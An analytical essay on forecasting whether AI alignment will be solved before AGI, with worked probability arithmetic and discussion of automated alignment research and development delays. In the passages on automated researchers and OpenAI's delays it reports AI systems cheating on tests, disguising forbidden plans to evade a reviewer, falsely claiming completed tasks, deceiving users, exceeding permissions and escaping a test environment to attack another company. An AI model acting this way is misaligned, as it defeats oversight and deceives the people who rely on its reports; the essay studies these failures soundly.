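The worked figures from here on are arithmetic on chosen inputs, not published forecasts. Suppose a forecaster expects alignment in 2037, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and AGI in 2033, with a standard deviation of 5 years. The gap, measured as the AGI date minus the alignment date, has a median of −4 years and a standard deviation of √(100 + 25), or 11.2 years. Dividing the median by the standard deviation gives −0.36, so the probability that alignment comes first is Φ(−0.36), or 36%.

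She expects AGI four years before alignment but still gives alignment a better than one in three chance of coming first, because four years is small compared with the uncertainty of 11 years. The next table uses different inputs from hers.

| Alignment | AGI | Probability that alignment comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2037 ± 10 | 2033 ± 5 | 36% |
| 2037 ± 10 | 2028 ± 5 | 21% |
| 2047 ± 10 | 2033 ± 5 | 11% |
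| 2037 ± 3 | 2033 ± 2 | 13% |
| 2037 ± 20 | 2033 ± 5 | 42% |

The last two rows keep the medians from the first row and change only her confidence. The probability that alignment comes first falls to 13% when she is more certain of both dates, and rises to 42% when she is much less certain about alignment. If she kept widening the alignment curve, the probability would approach 50%. A probability of about 40% may therefore mean that the prospects for alignment research are good, or it may mean only that the forecaster has very little idea when alignment will be solved. The 2022 calculation is closer to the second case.

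The formula also assumes that the two dates are independent, so knowing when AGI arrived wouldn't help her estimate when alignment was solved. They probably aren't independent, since the same AI systems could speed up both.

### Dates that have already passed

A bell curve extends forever in both directions, so part of the 2037 curve falls in the past. About 7% of its probability falls before the start of 2022, which implies a 7% chance that someone had solved alignment before the London meeting. By the start of December 2026, about 16% was in the past.

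A forecaster who is sure that nobody has solved alignment should remove that 16% and scale up the rest so that it adds to 100% again. If *p* is the share in the past and *F*(*t*) is the original probability of a solution by year *t*, the corrected probability is

(*F*(*t*) − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

The median moves to the year when the original curve reached 58%, about 2039. So even someone who fully accepted the 2022 curve at the time should now expect alignment two years later than the original median, because four years have passed without a solution.

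The same correction would have lowered Apart Research's 2022 result from 59% to 55%, because about 8% of the curve was already in the past on the day of publication.

In the example with AGI in 2033, both curves need correcting, because about 11% of the AGI curve also falls before December 2026. Removing the past dates from both curves lowers the probability that alignment comes first from 36% to 28%. The alignment curve loses more because it is wider, so more of it fell on past dates, and those dates made up a large part of alignment's chance of coming first.

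She can remove all the probability on past dates if she is forecasting the believed date, but she might keep a little if she is forecasting the true date, in case something like the rejected method already exists.

With this correction, the 2022 calculation can be repeated with current AGI forecasts. The October 2026 Metaculus forecast for the first general AI has a median of November 2030. Comparing it with the 2037 curve, after past dates are removed, gives a 19% to 34% chance that alignment comes first. The range is wide because the quartiles don't determine how late the last quarter of AGI dates falls. The chance is near 19% if most of that quarter falls in the late 2030s, and near 34% if most of it falls after 2060.

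So the probability that alignment comes first is now roughly half the 2022 figure, because AGI forecasts have changed and four years have passed without a solution. The alignment curve still has the same centre and width.

### No solution, late use and late AGI

The bell curve also assumes that alignment will eventually be solved. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that it never will be has to multiply her result by 0.8, which reduces 36% to 29%. The same adjustment would reduce Apart Research's 59% to 47%.

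She may care more about the deployment date. If companies take two years to build a method into their models, researchers have to find it at least two years before AGI. Adding two years to the alignment median changes the gap from −4 years to −6 and lowers the probability from 36% to 30%. A five-year delay would lower it to 21%.

Two years is close to John Wentworth's estimate of the delay. He thinks it would take about 18 months to implement whatever the best current alignment idea is, test it in a basic way and deploy it. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a reply to his post, mostly agrees with his premises but not with his conclusions about research strategy. Eighteen months may be too short for a method that developers have to apply from the start of training. Such a method would have to be ready by the day a company starts training its first AGI, which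 could be months before anyone knows that it is one.

A bell curve for AGI also lacks the long right tail of most real forecasts, and adding one makes alignment more likely to come first. If the forecaster moves a tenth of her AGI probability to dates after 2060 or to "never", her AGI median shifts by less than a year, but the probability that alignment comes first rises from 36% to 42%. This is because alignment comes first in nearly all the cases where AGI arrives after 2060 or never.

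| Change to the example | Probability that alignment comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Remove dates before December 2026 from both curves | 28% |
| 20% chance that nobody ever solves alignment | 29% |
| Two-year delay before companies use the solution | 30% |
| 10% chance that AGI arrives after 2060 or never | 42% |
| The first three changes together | 16% |
| All four changes together | 22% |

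In the last two rows, both "never" probabilities are the forecaster's beliefs as of December 2026. If, before the curve began, she had given alignment a 20% chance of never being solved, the years without a solution should have raised that figure a little as well.

Some of the corrections are more certain than others. The one for dates that have already passed is indisputable, but the length of the delay is a guess that engineers could improve on. The probability of "never" depends on the arguments about whether a solution exists. A forecaster who accepted the more pessimistic arguments could easily put it at 60%, and all four corrections together would then give an 11% chance that alignment comes first.

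### A constant chance each year

A bell curve suits the completion date of a project that advances steadily, such as digging a long tunnel. Early completion is very unlikely because so much work remains, and most of the probability falls around the planned date. Solving alignment might instead depend on someone having the right idea, which could happen next week or in fifty years.

Machine learning has had ideas like this. For years, most researchers used an S-shaped function to compute each artificial neuron's output in a neural network. Many later switched to the ReLU, a simpler function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. This made deep networks easier to train. The change takes one line of code, so people could have adopted it long before they did.

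The simplest model of such an idea uses a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of finding it in the next year is always the same if nobody has found it yet. If the idea takes *m* years to find on average, then

P(found within *t* years) = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

If alignment depends on a lucky idea that takes 30 years on average, the chance of solving it within five years is 1 − e^(−5/30), or 15%. If it is a long project, with a completion date that follows a bell curve centred 30 years from now with a standard deviation of 10 years, the chance is only 0.6%. Two forecasters could therefore agree that alignment is about 30 years away and still differ by a factor of 25 on the chance that it will come within five years.

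If five years pass without the idea, the expected wait under the constant-hazard model is still 30 years, so the forecast date moves five years later. By contrast, more than four years without a solution moved the 2037 bell curve by only two years.

If AGI also has a constant hazard rate, the comparison becomes very simple. Let *x* be the yearly rate for alignment and *y* the yearly rate for AGI. Then

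P(alignment first) = *x* / (*x* + *y*).

Suppose the yearly chances of solving alignment and of reaching AGI are constant. If the average wait is 30 years for alignment and 10 years for AGI, the rates are 1/30 and 1/10 per year, and alignment has a 25% chance of coming first. That chance stays at 25% until one of them happens. A constant rate is less plausible for AGI than for alignment, because forecasters can see coding speed and other measures of AI progress rising each year.

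Alignment also probably needs more than one idea. If it needs two, and researchers look for both at once with an average wait of 30 years for each, the chance of having both within five years is 15% of 15%, or a little over 2%. With three ideas it is about 0.4%. Epoch AI describes a similar forecast for whole brain emulation, the simulation of an entire human brain on a computer, which arrives only when the last of its ingredients does. These include fast enough hardware and a detailed enough brain scan. Epoch warns that the ingredients may not be independent, because progress on one may speed up another. The same is probably true of alignment, where one good idea could make the next easier to find, so 2% may be too low for two ideas.

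The 30-year average is itself a guess. Another model in Epoch's review, by Tom Davidson, avoids having to guess it. He treats AGI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far, and lowers the estimated chance of success after each failure. A forecaster can apply the same rule to alignment. If the chance of success in the first year of research was 1/*k*, and *n* years have since passed without success, the chance of success within the next *t* years is

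*t* / (*n* + *k* + *t* − 1).

When *k* is 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from even odds of success in the first year. Suppose alignment research began in 2001 and has gone 26 years without a solution by the end of 2026. Laplace's rule then gives a 16% chance of a solution within the next five years, almost the same as the 30-year average gave. If research began in 2016, the chance is 29%.

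Davidson thinks a 50% chance of success is far too high for the first year of AGI research, and it seems too high for alignment as well. If the first year's chance was 1% instead, the probability of solving alignment within the next five years is about 4% for either starting date. The forecaster's opinion about the first year then affects the result much more than the record of failures does, because 26 years without a solution is roughly what anyone would expect if each year's chance was around 1%.

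She also has to decide what counts as a trial. Davidson considers calendar years, months and researcher-years. If each researcher-year is a separate trial, a field that doubles in size makes twice as many attempts per year, so the date of a solution depends on how many people work on alignment.

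## How the two dates affect each other

A reader of Apart Research's 2022 post objected that the two dates were very unlikely to be independent, and listed several reasons. AI could help develop better-aligned AI, and new ways of building AGI could suggest new approaches to alignment. Progress on alignment probably also brings AGI closer. An AI takeover would also reduce people's ability to find a solution. Apart Research agreed that many such links were possible.

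The objection is correct, but it doesn't show whether 59% was too high or too low, because some of these links make alignment more likely to come first and others make it less likely.

### Adding a correlation

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive correlation between the dates means that if AGI arrives earlier than expected, someone will probably solve alignment earlier too. A negative correlation means that if AGI arrives early, the solution will probably come late, perhaps because companies moved their alignment researchers onto other work. The original formula assumes a correlation of zero.

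Let *ρ* be the correlation. As before, alignment has median *a* and standard deviation *s*, and AGI has median *g* and standard deviation *r*. The median gap between the dates stays the same, but its standard deviation becomes √(*s*² + *r*² − 2*ρsr*), so

P(alignment first) = Φ[(*g* − *a*) / √(*s*² + *r*² − 2*ρsr*)].

The next table applies this to the forecaster who expects alignment in 2037 ± 10 and AGI in 2033 ± 5.

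| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | Probability that alignment comes first |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 13.2 years | 38% |
| 0 | 11.2 years | 36% |
| 0.5 | 8.7 years | 32% |
| 0.9 | 5.9 years | 25% |

She expects AGI four years before alignment, so alignment comes first only if it arrives early enough, or AGI late enough, to reverse that order. A reversal is less likely when the dates are positively correlated, because whatever brings alignment forward usually brings AGI forward too. A positive correlation therefore makes whichever has the earlier median more likely to come first. If she instead expected alignment four years before AGI, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 would raise her probability that alignment comes first from 64% to 75%. Alignment had the earlier median in the 2022 calculation, so a positive correlation would probably have raised its 59% probability.

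In her example, alignment still has a 21% chance of being solved before AGI even if the two dates are perfectly correlated, because the probability curve for alignment's date is twice as wide as the one for AGI's. If both dates are one standard deviation early, alignment is solved in 2027 and AGI arrives in 2028. Under this perfect correlation, alignment comes first only when both dates fall before 2029.

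This result is strange because most people who worry about alignment think researchers need more time, so they would expect alignment to do better when AGI is late. A single correlation can't express that. It also leaves both medians unchanged, whereas most of the links a reader would think of involve one date shifting the other. Working through the causes separately is more informative.

### Research that needs capable models

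Some alignment research can't start until there are models capable enough to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives this as his reason for thinking that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In his view, the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them.

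If he is right, alignment can't be solved long before AGI arrives. For example, if the crucial experiments take three years and need models that first appear two years before AGI, alignment would be solved a year after AGI, whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Delaying AGI would help only if it gave researchers more time between the first models worth studying and AGI.

This weakens one reason for optimism in the calculation that treats the two dates as independent, where alignment comes first in nearly all the cases in which AGI arrives after 2060. If AGI is late because the whole field has stalled, the models that alignment researchers need will be late too. But the link is only partial, because theoretical work doesn't need capable models, and if today's models are already good enough to study, researchers have much less need to wait for better ones.

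### Alignment work that brings AGI closer

Some alignment research makes AGI arrive sooner, because getting a model to do what people want is a commercial problem as well as a safety problem. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it follow instructions better, which makes it more useful to customers and to the engineers building its successor.

Whether such research helps depends on how far it moves each date. In the example, a research programme that brings alignment forward by two years and does not affect the date of AGI raises the probability that alignment comes first from 36% to 43%. If the programme also brings AGI forward by one year, the probability is 39%. If it brings AGI forward by three years, the probability falls to 33%, so by this measure the programme is harmful overall.

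Work that makes models more capable can also help alignment. Developers train models to reason in writing before they answer, mainly because this makes them better at difficult problems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that today's models often state a bad intention in this written reasoning, which makes their misalignment easier to catch. But they say that methods that work on today's models may not keep working beyond human level.

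### When a loss of control ends the research

If a misaligned AGI took over, people would probably never finish solving alignment. The reader of the 2022 post pointed out that the AI might still have reason to solve it, because it would face the same problem when it built its own successors. But its solution would make those successors pursue the AI's goals rather than human ones.

This link operates only after AGI has arrived first, so it doesn't change which date comes first. It does change how a forecaster should use the probability that nobody ever solves alignment. The earlier example multiplied 36% by 0.8 to account for a 20% chance of "never", which gave 29%. That is correct if the 20% comes from a belief that no solution exists. But if the forecaster thinks a solution exists, and her entire 20% comes from scenarios in which an AGI arrives first and takes over, those scenarios are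 already part of the 64% in which AGI comes first. Multiplying by 0.8 would count them twice, so her answer should stay at 36%.

Her "never" probably includes some of each. If she splits the 20% evenly, she should multiply by about 0.9, which gives 32%.

### How much faster alignment research would have to go

The link that matters most to AI companies' plans is automated alignment research, or alignment research done largely by AI systems. If it works, alignment could be solved much sooner than one would expect from the pace of human researchers.

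Suppose ten years of alignment work remain at today's pace, and AGI is six years away. Without any speed-up, AGI arrives with four years of work unfinished. If AI systems become useful research assistants only in the last two years, six years of work will remain when they do. To finish before AGI, the research then has to go three times as fast as today.

More generally, if *W* years of work remain, AGI is *T* years away, and the speed-up lasts for the final *L* years, the research must go faster by a factor of

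*k* = (*W* − *T* + *L*) / *L*.

The factor rises quickly if the help comes late.

| When the speed-up starts | Required factor |
|---|---|
| 4 years before AGI | 2 |
| 2 years before AGI | 3 |
| 1 year before AGI | 5 |
| 6 months before AGI | 9 |

These figures assume that AI speeds up only alignment research. The same systems would probably also speed up capabilities research, the work of making AI more capable. Suppose that both go three times as fast after the fourth year. The last two years of capabilities work then take eight months. Alignment researchers also do two years' worth of work in those eight months, which brings their total to six years' worth out of ten. They would have reached the same point when AGI arrived if AI had sped up neither field, so an equal speed-up brings both dates forward without changing their order.

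Whether alignment is solved before AGI therefore depends on the ratio between the two speed-ups. At the four-year mark, six years of alignment work and two years of capabilities work remain, so alignment research has to speed up three times as much as capabilities research. If AI makes capabilities research 1.7 times as fast, as the AI Futures Project estimates, alignment research would have to go about five times as fast as it does without AI.

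The one advantage of an equal speed-up is that it makes a delay more valuable. Without it, a developer ready to build AGI would have to wait four years for alignment researchers to finish. With research going three times as fast, the wait is 16 months. The shorter wait is possible only if the developer can safely use its most capable existing systems for alignment research in the meantime.

Some parts of alignment work may not speed up at all. These might include experiments that have to run for weeks, or judgements about what a result means. Suppose AI does 80% of a ten-month project ten times as fast, and people do the rest at their usual pace. The AI's share takes 0.8 months and the human share takes two, so the project takes 2.8 months, about 3.6 times as fast. If AI can do only 60% of the work, the project takes 4.6 months, and the speed-up falls to about 2.2. To triple the pace, AI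 has to take over at least two thirds of the work, even if it does its share instantly.

### What automated researchers have done so far

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) asked whether language models could help alignment researchers as much as they were already helping to build their successors. Anthropic had built agents to work on training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and it reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. This is a small-scale version of the problem people will face when they try to supervise a superintelligence.

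A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking. Five agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, train a small model with it for about half an hour, and check the model's score. The agents could read each other's results, and they continued until they stopped making progress, for up to 48 hours.

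The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

If a model behaves well on 60% of a test before training and on 90% afterwards, the method has closed 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean so that an agent couldn't score well by improving on only one. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

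The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and it worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For almost every failure, it reduced the bad behaviour in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke that behaviour.

The comparison with people is less convincing. The researchers paid 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each designing a method. These people submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. For each failure, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. But the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' figure is the best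 of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. The result is good evidence that many cheap attempts with feedback beat one careful attempt without any. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers paid the people $150 an hour.

They also started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. This suggests that agents don't need people to tell them which methods to try on problems like these. But people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them.

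In another experiment, closer to what AI companies would need, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

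A weaker model did most of the measured alignment work on a stronger one in less than three days. However, the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A threefold speedup would look easy if the result held for alignment in general, but nobody knows how much of the remaining work consists of reducing known failures with good tests. If a third of it does, AI could do that third instantly and speed up the whole by a factor of only 1.5.

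The researchers suspect that alignment research may speed up less than capabilities research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour to train and could be checked with an existing test. More serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. New failures may have no test. Capabilities researchers usually get feedback sooner, so their work could speed up more even if automated alignment research succeeds.

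### Whether to trust the results

Under the usual plan for automated alignment research, developers first build agents that can run experiments, then check that these agents aren't "scheming", or secretly pursuing a goal of their own. They use those agents to study whether the next generation is safe, use that generation to study the one after it, and hand over more of the research each time. Once the agents are better than people at all of the research, they take main responsibility for it.

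The argument in favour is that each step is small. The first agents have to align only a system slightly more capable than themselves, and people can still check much of what they do. If the new system is aligned, it can help with a problem that would have been too hard for the first agents.

Good tests also reduce how much people have to trust the agents. In the August study, another AI read each agent's code before it ran, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the final test. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. But Chen and colleagues caution that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

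Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming. They worry about tasks that have no clear test and that people are bad at judging, such as deciding whether an experiment on a small model provides any evidence about a much larger one. Agents trained on human approval learn to produce work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for, such as naming a file in a way that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming.

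There is some evidence that models misreport their work when a task is too hard for them. The same paper cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. It also cites a finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task 29% of the time. People can usually catch this in coding by running the program, but they have no equivalent check for a claim that a future system will be safe.

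Combining many results creates a further problem, even if each one is sound, because their errors may not be independent. Suppose ten studies look for scheming in a new system, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and will all miss the scheming if that theory is wrong. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten miss the scheming is at least 10%, about a million times higher. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions like this, and nobody may know which ones they share.

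In most sciences, later experiments would expose such a mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues worry, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that in alignment those experiments might come too late.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much of alignment can be turned into problems with reliable tests. Researchers have proposed ways to make more of it reliably testable, such as having two AI systems debate a claim so that a person has to judge only one disputed point. These methods can't yet combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence.

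Automated research could therefore affect the believed date and the true date very differently. Thousands of persuasive studies could convince specialists within a year that someone had solved alignment, while the true date hardly changed. A forecaster estimating the true date should count only the speed-up in research whose errors somebody would catch.

### Delays when alignment isn't ready

Developers can also postpone AGI because alignment isn't ready. A late alignment solution then makes AGI late too, so the two dates are positively correlated. In the earlier table, a positive correlation made alignment less likely to come first, but this one makes it more likely. Developers delay in this way only when AGI would otherwise come first, so the delay can change the order only by putting alignment first.

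If every developer close to AGI would wait up to *D* years for a solution, alignment comes first whenever it arrives less than *D* years after AGI would have. With independent dates, the formula becomes

P(alignment first) = Φ[(*g* + *D* − *a*) / √(*s*² + *r*²)].

In the example, being willing to delay AGI by one year raises the probability that alignment is solved first from 36% to 39%. Two years raises it to 43%, and five years to 54%. A delay has more effect when the two dates are more strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, two years raises the probability from 25% to 37%, because there are more cases in which alignment would otherwise have been solved shortly after AGI.

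In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment concerns, having planned to release it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its permissions.

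This shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a release because of a failed alignment test, but not that it will delay AGI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI is keeping the underlying model and will train it further for future versions of GPT-6. Engineers can learn from an unreleased model and use it to build the next one. A forecasting question that requires a public description of the system might therefore resolve later, even if somebody has AGI just as soon.

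Delays to training and internal use matter more, and OpenAI has had some of those too. That summer, hundreds of its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped training new models for two weeks while it improved its safeguards, and that the release of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, slipped by some weeks. OpenAI had already paused some internal work on Astra because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That concern was about the model's abilities rather than its goals, so even perfect alignment tests wouldn't have prevented the delay. OpenAI has since added an alignment evaluation that can block a model before its own staff use it, and a failure at that stage could slow the research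 that leads to AGI.

All of these delays lasted weeks, but Amodei wants a longer one. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies need to slow down. In the example, an extra year or two raises the probability that alignment comes first by only three to seven percentage points. The gain would be larger if AI had tripled the pace of alignment research by then, since two years would produce as much work as six years at today's pace. Extra time might also make AI safer without completely solving alignment, a benefit that isn't measured by which date comes first.

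Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the AI Futures Project does not expect a year or two to be enough to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. It also modelled a proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The group estimates that doing this for every improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

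Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait. The group expects this to delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay them by only two or three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect. Even a five-month delay would raise the probability in the example by only about one percentage point.

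The formula also assumes that every developer close to AGI would wait. If only the leader waits, its nearest rival can still build AGI, so a company with a six-month lead can delay AGI by at most six months on its own. Anthropic changed its policy for this kind of reason in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but its new Responsible Scaling Policy no longer commits it to pause when it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Any delay is therefore likely to be shorter in a close race, which is when alignment researchers would have the least time.

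In November, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why the company would find out in time if that belief were wrong. A test can delay a release only if it detects the problem. If an alignment method stopped working only once models became too capable to check, a company using it would see good results on every model it could check and would have no reason to wait.

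## Estimating the date from effort and difficulty

The calculations about faster research and longer delays started from an assumed amount of unfinished work, such as ten years at today's pace. A forecaster can instead try to estimate what share of the work researchers have already done and how fast the field is growing, and use these to calculate when they will finish.

The unit of work is the person-year, one person working full time for one year. Suppose the number of people working on alignment has long grown by a steady fraction *g* each year. The total number of person-years they have worked then grows at the same rate. If they have done a fraction *f* of the work, the number of years left is

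*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(1 + *g*).

For example, a field that has done a quarter of the work and doubles the amount completed every four years will finish in eight years, after two more doublings.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

In mid-2023, Chris Olah of Anthropic posted a diagram of opinions about how hard alignment is. Its axis runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P versus NP" to "impossible". Apollo was the American programme that landed people on the Moon. P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether a computer could quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The curve for Anthropic's view peaks between steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak near impossible.

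*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) expanded the scale and described alignment research as dealing with these scenarios one after another. Researchers can do that without knowing which scenario is real, but a forecaster who wants a date has to choose one or divide her probability among them.

### Putting person-years on the scale

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a March post on the forum LessWrong, assigns an amount of work to each of these labels. Its author asked the language models Claude and ChatGPT to estimate the person-years behind each problem, so the figures are rough guesses.

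| Problem | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP | 1971 onwards | 3,000–6,000 so far |
| Alignment and AI safety | 2001 onwards | 3,600–27,000 so far |

The steam-engine figure covers only people whose main job was safety. Boiler inspectors make up about two thirds of it. Claude estimated their work at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, based on 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years. Those numbers multiply to between 22,500 and 67,500 person-years. The profession may have reached that size only near the end of the period, which could explain the lower estimate, but the total could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

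The Apollo figure covers all of rocketry because the author saw no clear way to separate safety from the rest of the engineering. About 97% of that total falls after 1958, when the US government began spending enormous sums.

P versus NP has taken far less work than Apollo. The author guesses that it will need 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total, close to the figure for steam-engine safety. P versus NP ranks above Apollo on Olah's scale because few people can work on it and it seems to need new ideas, which more money and staff may not produce. A forecaster who thinks alignment resembles P versus NP can't estimate a date from the number of people working on it.

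The language models' estimates differed most for alignment itself. Claude's ran from 3,800 to 12,600 person-years, while ChatGPT's highest was 12,000 to 26,000. The author couldn't find a clear reason for the gap and considered whether one of the models was deliberately distorting its answer. He took the lowest and highest figures from all the estimates, added a little for research into how language models learn, and used about 10,000 as the middle of the range.

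### The size and growth of the field

Most of those estimates start from McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, who counted about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and another 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. He found that the technical workforce was growing by 21% a year. If it has always grown at that rate, the person-years worked so far come to

600 / (1 − 1/1.21) ≈ 3,500.

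That is almost exactly the bottom of the 3,600–27,000 range. The higher figures come from including people McAleese left out, such as academics who spend part of their time on safety.

McAleese's growth rate is probably too low. He assumed that each organisation has had its present staff since it was founded, so he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010. This inflates the early totals and makes later growth look slower. When a reader objected that the field had at most 30 people in 2015, McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. His separate counts of 300 technical workers in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26% a year, although the later count covers more organisations. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training programme for safety researchers, estimates growth at about 25%.

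McAleese may also be missing people. He counts only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic, because he leaves out teams that don't work on safety full time. One reader suspected he was undercounting the field by 50–100%. If he misses the same share every year, the undercount doesn't change his estimate of the growth rate.

Another reader compared his figures with data on capabilities researchers and concluded that the capabilities group was growing by 30–40% a year. If so, safety researchers are a shrinking share of the people working on AI, even though their number grows each year.

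### From a share of the work to a date

The formula doesn't use the number of person-years, only the growth rate and the share of the work that researchers have done. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* bases that share on what it calls a gut feeling. It estimates that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding the laborious, detailed work that AI might soon do under supervision. It expresses much more confidence that alignment is not 40% done.

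He uses person-years to compare alignment with steam-engine safety and rocketry. Steam-engine safety had taken 10,000 person-years by about 1880–1890, when engineers had nearly finished. Rocketry had taken the same amount by about 1950, when engineers in the US had fired most of their captured German V-2 missiles and were beginning to design an upgraded version. He thinks alignment is less advanced than steam-engine safety was after that much work, but more advanced than rocketry was.

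His argument for the second half of that is weak. He points out that stock market investors are already betting heavily that companies can build and control AGI, whereas in 1954 few people took a Moon landing seriously. But investors can be right about AGI without knowing anything about alignment, and a company can make money from a system before anyone discovers that it is misaligned.

His better evidence is that language models have removed some old problems. Researchers used to worry that human values were too complicated to write down as a goal for an AI. He estimates that a passable description would take roughly a gigabyte, which is far too much to write by hand but easy for a language model to learn from text. Researchers also worried that an AI might develop concepts so alien that people couldn't explain a request to it, but a system that learned from human writing shares most of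 our concepts. Neither development makes an AI care about human values, and he says the risk of extinction comes from an AI that understands what people want and doesn't care.

If the field keeps growing by 20% a year, the total work it has done by 2031 will be about two and a half times the total by 2026. The author therefore projects that alignment will be about 25% done by then if it is 10% done now, and about 50% done if it is 20% done now. If growth rose at once to 50% a year, the total would quadruple and the projections would be 40% and 80%. The workforce would grow 7.6-fold in those five years, but the total would rise more slowly because it includes the earlier years, when the field was small.

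The same arithmetic gives completion dates, which the post does not include. The dates in the second column are for growth that suddenly rises from 20% to 50%, and those in the last column are for a field that stops growing.

| Share done in March 2026 | 20% growth | 50% growth | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Late 2038 | Autumn 2033 | 2075 |
| 20% | Early 2035 | Late 2031 | 2048 |

Alignment therefore takes about 9 to 13 years from March 2026 at 20% growth and 6 to 8 years at 50%. The date in the 20% row is when researchers finish the conceptual work, assuming AI has done the detailed work by then.

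All four dates that assume growth are later than November 2030, the Metaculus median for the first general AI. By that month, alignment would be 23% to 47% done at 20% growth, and 35% to 71% done at 50% growth. The dates for 20% growth fall on either side of 2037, the guess from the 2022 London meeting, but this is weak support for that guess because the dates and the guess both depend on intuition.

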